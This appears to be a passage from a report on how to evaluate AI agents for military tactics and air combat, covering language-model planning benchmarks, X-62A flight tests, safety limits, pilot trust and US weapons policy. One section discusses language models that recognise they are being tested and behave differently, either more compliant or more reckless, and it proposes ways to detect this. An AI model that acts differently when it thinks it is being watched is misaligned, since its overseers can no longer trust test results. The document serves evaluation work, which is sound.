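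*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance with the laws of war in 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. In tests run in January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 complied at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Even 92% is low for a rule with no exceptions. At that rate, a model would have about a 66% chance of complying throughout a mission with five such points, if the points were independent. Newer models may do better.

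Military law experts wrote the checklists behind these scores, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Two of those judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also finished first and second in the evaluation. This doesn't prove favouritism, but human graders should re-mark a sample to check for it. Evaluators should also count refusals separately, because a refusal breaks no law but leaves the commander without a plan. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios.

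Li and colleagues graded written answers without running them in a simulator, so they could have missed violations that appear only in execution. In the StarCraft experiment, a unit given the basic movement order would fight any enemy it met on the way. A plan could rule out attacking a hospital but still use that order to send a tank past it, and the tank would fire if an enemy stood next to the building. An evaluator has to check where the shots landed to catch this.

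### Does it win?

In the StarCraft experiment, the best version of the system scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert and lost more of its own units. The expert could change orders throughout the battle, while the model gave each unit a single order at the start. This gave the expert an advantage.

In other respects the test was easy. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, and the strongest results came after people gave the model tactical advice, such as splitting the ground force in two and sending it at both enemy artillery units, so those scores partly reflect the advice. Goecks and Waytowich ran each version 50 times, but this was ten runs of each of five plans, and the game has very little randomness, so the effective sample is closer to five than to 50. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, and the experiment now matters mainly for its design.

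Huang and colleagues ran a stronger test with newer models. Their two-dimensional simulator pits bombers and fighters against air defences around a command centre, and an attack succeeds if it destroys the centre. The attackers follow the written plan without changing it, while the defenders react. One defender is fairly simple, and the other uses a small language model, trained on records of simulated battles, to predict where the attackers will go.

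| Plans written by | Simple defender, easy / difficult | Predicting defender, easy / difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' multi-agent planner | not reported | 62% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 55% | 48% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% / 65% | 44% / 53% |
| GLM-5 | 28% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% / 4% | 4% / 1% |

The multi-agent planner divides the work, with one agent finding routes, another estimating the results and a third writing the orders. Against the predicting defender, its success rate averaged 61%, compared with 49% for Gemini. The single models' percentages are all multiples of one seventy-fifth, which suggests 75 runs per setting, although the paper's appendix gives 100. With 75 runs, the margin of error on each figure is up to 11 points, so the planner's lead is only just large enough to take seriously. The paper's headline gain of 19.4% is a relative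 increase against the simple defender, where success rose 14 percentage points, from 72% for a single model to 86% for the planner. Removing the route-finding agent cut success to 65%, below the single model, so dividing the work didn't help without good routes.

The choice of defender had a large effect. When Huang and colleagues replaced the simple defender with GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, the attackers did better in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On the easy setting, the success rate of Qwen's plans rose from 7% to 67%. The averages reported for the 67% result are all multiples of one third, so it may rest on as few as three runs. Still, an evaluator who used an untested language model as the enemy could easily make poor plans look good.

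Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans by reading them, and compared both rankings with the simulator's. The language model picked the same best and worst plans as the simulator, but ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in simulation. The experts' ranking was closer to the simulator's overall, although they put the winning plan second. Reading seems a reasonable way to discard bad plans before simulating the rest, though seven plans are too few to establish much. Also, the plan ranked last has the highest success rate in another of the paper's tables, unless the labels there refer to different plans.

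Evaluators also need to compare a system's wins with what it could achieve without the language model. *JEV-Star* (2026) pairs GPT-6, as planner, with a fast controller for small StarCraft II battles. It records seven wins for the pair and three for the controller alone, but on one map the controller won twice alone and only once with GPT-6. To measure what the planner adds, an evaluator would give the pair and the controller alone the same number of attempts from the same starting positions.

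Issuing orders with few errors also doesn't guarantee that a model will win. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played timed games of Risk. Claude made fewer operating errors than Gemini, but Gemini won the comparison because it more often followed one conquest with a long series of others. Gemini took six or more territories on 38.7% of its turns, compared with 28.9% for Claude.

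The rules of a game can also influence how language models play. Of the 54 matches in *Age of LLM*, 46 ended in a nuclear victory and only four in conquest, although conquests took about 12 turns on average and nuclear victories about 19. The paper suggests that the models tried conquest too rarely. But the 12-turn average covers only successful conquests, and a failed invasion may make defeat more likely.

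### The same facts in different words

A sound tactician should make much the same plan whether the situation report lists the tanks or the infantry first. To test this, the evaluator rewrites the report several ways without changing the facts, for example by reordering the units, converting distances to miles, or swapping the names of the two sides.

A language model often gives different answers to the same text, so the evaluator first needs to know how much its plans vary when the text stays the same. Suppose it attacks across the northern bridge in 70 of 100 runs with the original text. A drop to 64 with a reworded version could easily be chance, but a drop to 40 means the wording is affecting the plan. The evaluator should then run both sets of plans and compare their win rates, because a change in win rate is more serious than a change of route, and two routes may work equally well.

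The test also needs a version in which an important fact does change, such as the enemy destroying the northern bridge. A model that keeps sending tanks there is consistent only because it isn't using the information.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, found another way to get a falsely reassuring result. They built a benchmark for military plans and tested whether describing a scenario differently changed the score. The score did not change at all, because their software stored the description but never used it to write the plan. After they fixed this, the description changed the score by 0.066. Their planner was a simple random program, and the repair itself made it respond to the description, so neither result applies to language models. The mistake is easy to repeat, however, so evaluators should inspect the exact text that reaches the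 model. Neither Goecks and Waytowich nor Huang and colleagues report a rewording test.

### Do the reasons match the actions?

Some of the software in the July DASH trial explained its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence. That confidence is justified only if the explanations are accurate.

Many of the explanations that language models give for their plans can be checked against the orders. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, a fighter's attack briefly makes an air-defence unit fire more slowly and less accurately. A model might explain that the fighters will attack first to open a gap for the bombers. If the effect lasts three seconds and the fighters strike at second 5, the gap closes at second 8. Bombers that arrive at second 9 are too late to use it, so the orders don't carry out the good tactics described in the explanation.

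A model's explanation can fit its orders without being the reason it chose them. The evaluator can test this by changing the fact given in the explanation and running the request again. For example, if the explanation for choosing the northern bridge is that only one enemy unit guards it, the evaluator moves four more enemy units there. If the model still picks the northern bridge, and the explanation is now its short approach road, the model was probably choosing for some other reason. One such case is weak evidence, since there may be several good reasons for a choice, but a pattern across many scenarios would show that commanders shouldn't rely on the explanations.

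### Models in simulated crises

Some researchers put language models in charge of whole countries. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), reported that the models of the time behaved differently from human experts. Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), ran 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, across six scenarios. Some games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, while others could run for 40. In Clausewitz's terms, whether to escalate a crisis is mostly a strategic decision. Studies like these can show how readily a model escalates, which matters if a tactical agent has the authority to start or widen a fight. They don't test whether the model can time an attack, ration missiles or keep its aircraft out of range.

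### When the model recognises the test

The dogfighting agents of 2020 received only numbers about the two aircraft, so they could not recognise a test. A language model is trained on text about wargames, benchmarks and AI evaluations, and may recognise that it is in one. That could lead it to follow the rules more carefully than it would in a real operation, because tests are graded, or to accept heavy losses, because nobody dies in a simulation. In either case, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

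Direct evidence from combat simulations is scarce, but one of Li and colleagues' results shows how much a model can infer. They replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A" and removed the names of places and weapons. All three commercial models still refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to company policies on sensitive politics. If so, the models must have identified the conflict from the remaining text.

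A model tested on a historical battle may have memorised how it ended. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving each model the start of a scenario and seeing whether it continued with the real history. They could run a stronger statistical test only on openly available models, because it needs internal probabilities that aren't available for the commercial ones. An evaluator can work around memorisation by changing the facts that decided the battle, so that the historical answer is wrong.

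Clues like those that let a model recognise a battle can also reveal that it is being tested. Combat simulations contain many such clues, including round coordinates, ten-digit unit numbers and an enemy that never moves. An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for words such as "exercise" or "benchmark", although a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The evaluator can also use a separate session to show the model a mixture of simulated reports and records from live exercises, and ask which are which. If the mixture is even and the model is right about half the time, the simulated reports probably contain few obvious clues.

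The most useful test compares the model's behaviour in pairs of scenarios with the same tactical facts, one with clues that it is a test and one without. Suppose the model breaks a rule of engagement in 8 of 200 runs (4%) when the scenario looks like a test and in 20 of 200 (10%) when it looks real. That gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Removing the clues also changes the wording, so the evaluator should compare the gap with the one that ordinary rewording causes.

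*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a non-combat drone project in which the language model gets the same instructions, tools and safety layer whether the aircraft is simulated or real. This removes many of the clues that the model is in a simulation. Evaluators of AI tacticians could copy this arrangement, feed the model recorded data from a live exercise through the same interface, and see whether its orders become more or less cautious.

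## Moving the agent from the simulator to a real aircraft

A test flight puts the agent in a real aircraft, but the opponent, its missiles and the radar picture may all still be simulated. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers do this to test one difficult thing at a time and keep everything else under tight control. An evaluator reading about a test flight should therefore start by listing which parts of the fight were real.

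### What each step adds

Engineers usually begin on the ground, by running the agent on the aircraft's own computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This catches faults unrelated to tactics. The computer may be too slow to run the agent 50 times a second, round numbers differently from the training machine, or send the agent an altitude in metres when the input should be in feet.

The next step is to fly the real aircraft against a simulated opponent. A real engine takes time to respond, fuel burns off and the air is rough, so the test shows whether the agent can fly the manoeuvres it learned in the simulator. The aircraft can't collide with a simulated opponent, so if the agent turns straight into it, the evaluator can find the fault without losing two aircraft.

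Flying against a real opponent brings back the risk of collision, and the opposing pilot can get tired, make mistakes or change plans. Nobody fires real weapons, so a computer has to work out the hits, and any error in the simulated gun or missile carries over to the flight test. The agent may also still have unrealistically good information, for example if the other aircraft transmits its position by radio. If it relies on a live sensor instead, it has to act on measurements that are late, noisy or missing.

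Tests don't always take these steps in order. In April 2026, for example, a US test combined a live sensor with a real target aircraft, but the agent's task was to reach a good position rather than to win a fight.

### December 2022: simulated opponents

The main US test aircraft is the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew it in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) gives the flying time as more than 17 hours, or about 85 minutes a flight if all of it came from those 12 tests.

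Two programmes shared the aircraft. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had also run the 2020 trials, flew dogfights against simulated AI opponents. Agents from the laboratory's own programme flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range, also against a simulated opponent. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and all of them had to stay within the boundaries of real airspace.

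DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations supplied the dogfighting agents. The agents flew from varying starting positions, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the team had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA doesn't say what the differences were or how large they were, although measuring them is the main reason for such a flight.

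The simplest measure of the sim-to-real gap is

score in simulation − score in flight

with the same agent, opponents and starting positions in both. With so few flights, though, a win rate is a poor score to use. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its simulated fights and then nine out of 12 in the air. The gap looks like 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval on nine wins out of 12 runs from 43% to 95%, so there may be no gap at all. It is more informative to compare the simulator's prediction of the aircraft's speed, height and turn rate with the recorded values, second by second. Seventeen hours contain about 61,000 seconds, and even though neighbouring seconds are far from independent, that is much more evidence than 12 results.

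The X-62A could make the gap between simulation and real flight look smaller than it would be with other aircraft. Its software can make it handle like another aircraft, and in these tests it imitated an F-16. If the software uses the same kind of flight model that the agents trained on, the X-62A may match their training better than an ordinary F-16 would.

DARPA had planned to fly small drones before full-size aircraft, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more. This was probably sensible, because a small drone handles so differently from a fighter that the results might not have carried over. But the programme also gave up a chance to see what the agents did with nobody aboard to stop them, in aircraft cheap enough to let crash.

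### The dogfights of 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base. The F-16's pilot was free to react, and neither aircraft fired a weapon. According to the Air Force's account in Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team started with defensive manoeuvres to build up safety before moving to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. The X-62A carried a safety pilot throughout, but none had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

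The 2,000 ft figure helps in comparing these fights with the simulated match of 2020. If 1,200 mph was the closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart at their closest. By the standards of live training that is a demanding pass. Under the 2020 damage rule, however, an attacker that breaks off a perfect head-on pass at 2,000 ft collects only

(3000 − 2000)² / (3000 − 500)² = 16%

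of the damage it would do by continuing to 500 ft. Heron's agent had won by pressing on into the range that the 2023 aircraft stayed out of. The flights therefore can't have tested the winning tactic in the form that made it so effective, whatever simulated gun they used.

Kohler also reports 21 test flights across the whole campaign, including the work leading up to the dogfights, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Because the software changed so much, an evaluator can't treat the flights as 21 tests of one system. A fault that appeared on the third flight may have been gone by the fourth, and a new one may have appeared on the twentieth.

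Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the score, citing national security, and said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing. He has a point, since a handful of fights under strict safety limits would give a very uncertain win rate. But a table of starting positions, results and software versions would capture that nuance, and without one nobody outside the programme can tell whether the agents' success in simulation carried over to the real aircraft.

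Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024 while Shield AI's software fought another crewed F-16. The flight showed considerable official confidence in the aircraft but produced no published data on how well the agent fights.

### Safety pilots and enforced limits

Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that at the time of the dogfights there was no way to certify aircraft controlled by machine learning, whose reasoning can be hard to understand, as safe to fly. According to Kohler, such control had historically been off limits because it was high-risk and nothing independent of the agent could intervene. The X-62A's designers addressed this by adding an independent way to disengage the agent.

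A system like this can limit the agent's behaviour at several points. A penalty during training can teach an agent to keep its distance from other aircraft. Software outside the agent can monitor the aircraft's height, speed and separation, and disconnect the agent or correct its commands when they go beyond a limit. The safety pilot is the last resort. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's "safety trip system" with allowing engineers to change an agent and fly it again within hours. They can work that quickly because the safety of the flight doesn't depend on the agent. Proving each new version safe before flying it would take far longer.

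For the 2023 dogfights, the team wrote safety algorithms into the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. According to Breaking Defense, a DARPA video claimed that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Neither account explains which norms the agents had learned and which were enforced by other software, so it is unclear how far the claim reflects what the agents learned.

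Suppose agent A tries to come closer than 500 ft in one pass out of ten, and outside software stops 99% of those attempts, so the aircraft breaks the limit in one pass out of 1,000. Agent B has no outside software and tries to break the limit in one pass out of 1,000. Each has about a 90% chance of completing 100 passes without a violation, even though A tries to break the limit a hundred times as often.

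A clean record is good evidence that the agent, the software and the safety pilot worked as a combination on those flights. To judge the agent alone, the evaluator needs to know how often the software intervened and what manoeuvre the agent was attempting each time. The evaluator should also run simulated fights with the software turned off.

An agent can learn to depend on the software that protects it. If the software always pulls the aircraft up at 5,000 ft during training, and the agent loses no points when this happens, it has no incentive to learn to pull up by itself. This dependence doesn't show in its record until somebody removes the software. If an agent trained without the software, a sudden correction in the middle of a turn may put it in a situation it has never practised.

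The safety pilots' record also needs careful interpretation. Nobody has published the number of dogfights. If there were 20 independent dogfights with no intervention, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of necessary interventions would still be about 14%. A safety pilot who trusts the agent may also let a dangerous pass continue longer than a more cautious pilot would, so the absence of interventions partly depends on the pilot.

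In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested stricter limits, enforced from outside the agent, in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes safety rules that prevent an autonomous aircraft from violating limits its users have set. The same project installed an agent from an outside company. An air force that buys agents from several suppliers may not be able to inspect them all closely, so it makes sense to enforce the most important limits separately from the agents.

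In a war, a commander might lift some of these limits, such as the 500 ft rule. Flights made under the rule would provide very little evidence of how the agent behaves once it can fly closer, so before the rule is lifted, the developers would need to test the agent without it, at least in simulation and preferably with uncrewed aircraft.

### Missile evasion

In autumn 2025 the X-62A, a real aircraft, tried to dodge simulated missiles in flight as part of Have Remy, a project the Test Pilot School ran with Lockheed Martin. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the AI as detecting an incoming missile, but the warning was also simulated, so the flight didn't test detection.

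Aerospace America gives the fullest account, from people who took part. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with domain randomisation. It then moved the best agents through increasingly detailed simulators. In the last one, test pilot students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would soon experience in the air.

At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit by it or went outside the safety limits, and then the crew took over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight.

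Most of the agent's manoeuvres looked familiar, but one was unusual. To go left, a pilot would bank left and pull. The agent instead banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then went into a dive. The flight proved that a real aircraft can fly this manoeuvre. It is still unknown whether it would defeat a real missile, because the only missile that missed was simulated. Pilots might also reject it in a crewed aircraft, since a crew floating against their straps would find it hard to do anything else, but this would not be a problem in an uncrewed one.

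The people involved wanted to know whether the agents flew as they had in simulation, and all three whom Aerospace America interviewed agreed that the agents did. They stressed that they weren't trying to measure how many missiles the agents evaded, and some scenarios made escape impossible. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust" and says it tried out software that measures how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. Neither source gives a figure for that match, though it is the right thing to measure. Even a perfect match would only show that the simulator models the aircraft well, because the missile was simulated in both tests.

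Lockheed Martin's engineers also recreated in the simulator what the agents had done in the air. This let them find a fault, correct it and send an update to the aircraft within hours. An evaluator could use the same method to check an explanation of an agent's behaviour. If a strong crosswind supposedly caused a strange turn, adding that wind to the simulator should reproduce the turn.

### Intercepts with a live sensor

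The X-62A's next project, HAVE HEAT, used a real sensor and a real target. In April 2026 the aircraft carried a Legion Pod, which finds and tracks other aircraft by their heat, and an agent used the pod's data to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. An infrared sensor gives a good direction to a target but doesn't measure distance as directly as radar does, so the agent had to handle uncertainty about distance that the AlphaDogfight agents did not. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target.

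Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Ryan attributes the count to the Air Force, but Kohler's account of the project, written for the Air Force, doesn't include it, so the figure seems to come from the company that made both the agent and the sensor.

The count of 27 completed intercepts is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the agent tried 27 and completed them all, the 95% interval on its success rate runs from 87% to 100%. If it tried 40, its success rate was 68%. Intercepts on the same day share the same weather, target and sensor, so it might be fairer to count each flight once. Eight successful flights out of eight would give a lower limit of 63%.

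Lockheed Martin defines the task as reaching a "tactical intercept position". It reports no shots, real or simulated, and doesn't say whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape, so it would be wrong to count the 27 intercepts as combat wins. Intercepting an aircraft on a steady course is still a useful test of the link from sensor to controls, which the project set out to demonstrate.

### Ordinary fighters and longer ranges

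There is only one X-62A, which limits the number of test flights. The VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme adds a kit that lets an agent fly a standard F-16. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling one of these aircraft in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and the kit does not change the F-16's core software.

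DARPA's announcement shows that the team could connect an agent to an ordinary fighter, but it mentions no opponents, weapons or scores. An evaluator could fly the same frozen agent in the X-62A and a VENOM F-16 to see whether the X-62A's ability to imitate an F-16 had inflated the earlier results. Several VENOM aircraft could also fly together, whereas there is only one X-62A.

DARPA plans to use them in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, for combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI as now routine and calls these longer ranges the next step. Valpiani, who ran AIR until July, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

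Evaluators may learn less from flight tests of long-range combat than from flight tests of dogfights. A dogfight depends heavily on how the aircraft turn, and a flight test uses real aircraft for that part. Combat beyond visual range depends more on radar, missiles and who detects whom, which are the parts a flight test is most likely to simulate. An agent could fly a real F-16 perfectly and win only because the simulated missile performed better than a real one would.

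Saab has flown its AI agents in the Gripen E, a Swedish fighter already in service. In November 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported Saab's statement that an agent controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range, after the company's agents had accumulated millions of simulated flight hours. The report calls the capability "validated under real flight conditions", but doesn't say whether the opponents, sensors or weapons were real, or how often the agent won.

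| Test | Known to be real | Simulated | Result made public | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Aircraft | Opponents and weapons | "Some differences" from simulation | DARPA and the Air Force |
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Aircraft and crewed opponent | Weapons | No safety-pilot intervention | DARPA and the Air Force |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Aircraft | Missiles and warnings | Participants satisfied with the transfer | Lockheed Martin and participants |
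| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Aircraft, target and infrared sensor | No simulated weapon reported | 27 intercepts, attempts not given | Air Force; count from Lockheed Martin |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Agent controlled the aircraft | DARPA |
| Gripen E, reported November 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Agent flew long-range scenarios | Saab |

Every account in the table comes from an organisation that built, paid for or took part in the test. The accounts show steady engineering progress, from a single test aircraft to ordinary fighters and from simulated targets to real ones. But none includes a win rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much performance the agents lost on leaving the simulator.

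### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA wanted the AI to handle the dogfight while the human pilot managed the larger battle, which the pilot can't do if they keep looking up to check on the AI.

To measure trust, the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory fitted two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's physical responses. Test pilots flew them many times. The Test Pilot School held a follow-up event in simulators in late January 2023, and DARPA planned "trust-calibration flights" in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's announcement treats the sensor readings only as clues, which is right because a pilot's heart rate also rises in a hard turn, and a pilot may relax out of boredom. Pilots' actions are probably better evidence, such as how soon they take back control or how much of their other work they finish.

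High trust in the agent is useful only if it is justified. The table uses invented numbers for a pilot who can either let the agent fight or take over from it. Half the fights start from neutral positions and half with the enemy behind.

| What the pilot does | Wins from neutral | Wins with enemy behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lets the agent fight | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never lets the agent fight | 80% | 80% | 80% |
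| Lets it fight only from neutral | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The pilot with complete trust does slightly worse than the pilot with none. The best results come from calibrated trust, which matches the agent's reliability in each situation. A pilot who knows that the agent wins 77.5% of fights overall, but not when it does badly, would never use it.

Evaluators could test whether pilots' trust in the agent is calibrated by asking them before each fight how likely it is to win, then comparing their estimates with the results. In some fights, the evaluators should secretly make the agent worse, for example by delaying its sensor data. If the pilots' trust stays high in those fights, it doesn't depend on how reliable the agent is.

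Promoters of these projects often talk as if the goal were more trust. Lockheed Martin's OJ Sanchez told Defense One that people will have to get comfortable working alongside AI, and he presented Have Remy as part of that. Flying with an agent does teach pilots how it behaves. But a few smooth flights raise their confidence even though so few flights are unlikely to reveal rare failures, and what the pilots learned may be out of date after the next software change.

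### What US rules require

The current US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself.

The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

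Testing the agent against a fixed set of scripted opponents would not meet the requirement for adaptive adversaries. Training new opponents against the frozen agent and giving human pilots time to study it would come much closer. The directive's policy section sets no minimum win rate or number of trials, and leaves a senior official to oversee how thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

The older version said that testing should "ensure" these things. Scharre (2023) points out that "provide sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a learned policy will behave in every situation. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and people running a rushed programme will want the threshold to be low.

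Under a US Defense Department directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons, which must still be tested, and some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the department could waive the review when the need is urgent, and that research projects don't face it until they leave the science and technology stage. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. An experimental aircraft can therefore fly many dogfights with simulated weapons before the review applies.

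If an AI agent flies the aircraft but a human chooses each target, the weapon may count as semi-autonomous. If the agent also chooses the targets, it needs the senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of agreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap.

Retraining an agent may also require a new review, because a weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Engineers working on the X-62A changed agents within hours. At that pace, the department would need a practical test of what counts as a substantial change, since a small adjustment to a learned policy can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check. One option is to run a fixed set of thousands of simulated fights after every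 update, and to require a new review if any important result changes by more than an agreed amount.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development.

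The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due on 3 September. The department doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety tests.

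Written requirements don't show what programmes do in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says six of them had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the three-in-ten figure can't be applied to autonomous weapons. It is still worrying, because an enemy's behaviour can change after the last official test, and the department would rely on monitoring to detect that.

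### The enemy that test flights leave out

The T-38 pilot in HAVE HEAT and the F-16 pilots of 2023 were colleagues of the people running the tests. They could surprise the agent, but they had agreed on the airspace, the safety limits and when the flight would end. An enemy would look for ways to deceive the agent. A pilot might drop flares to confuse an infrared sensor, or make an obvious mistake to draw the agent towards a second aircraft that it hasn't detected. Testers can copy known deceptions and pay people to invent more, but they can't rehearse one that an enemy keeps secret until a war starts.

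Test pilots also expect to survive. In 2023, the F-16's pilot could accept a nose-to-nose pass knowing that both sides would break off and neither would fire. In combat, the same pilot might turn away much earlier out of fear, or press on to protect a friend. An agent that had learned to expect calm opponents could misjudge either reaction. Any agent would also lose information mid-fight if the enemy shot down a teammate whose radar it relied on. A tester can imitate this loss by cutting the data link, but the humans on the agent's side will still give their orders calmly because they know their teammate is safe.

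Foreign weapons are the hardest part to reproduce, because a simulated missile in a flight test is only as accurate as the estimate behind it. For example, intelligence analysts might believe that an enemy's missile can reach 60 kilometres, and the agent might learn to turn away at 65. If the missile can actually reach 80 kilometres, and the two aircraft are closing at 500 metres per second, the enemy can fire 30 seconds before the agent begins its turn. Real test flights would not expose the error, because the simulated missile would have the same 60-kilometre limit as it had in training, and the agent would escape every time.
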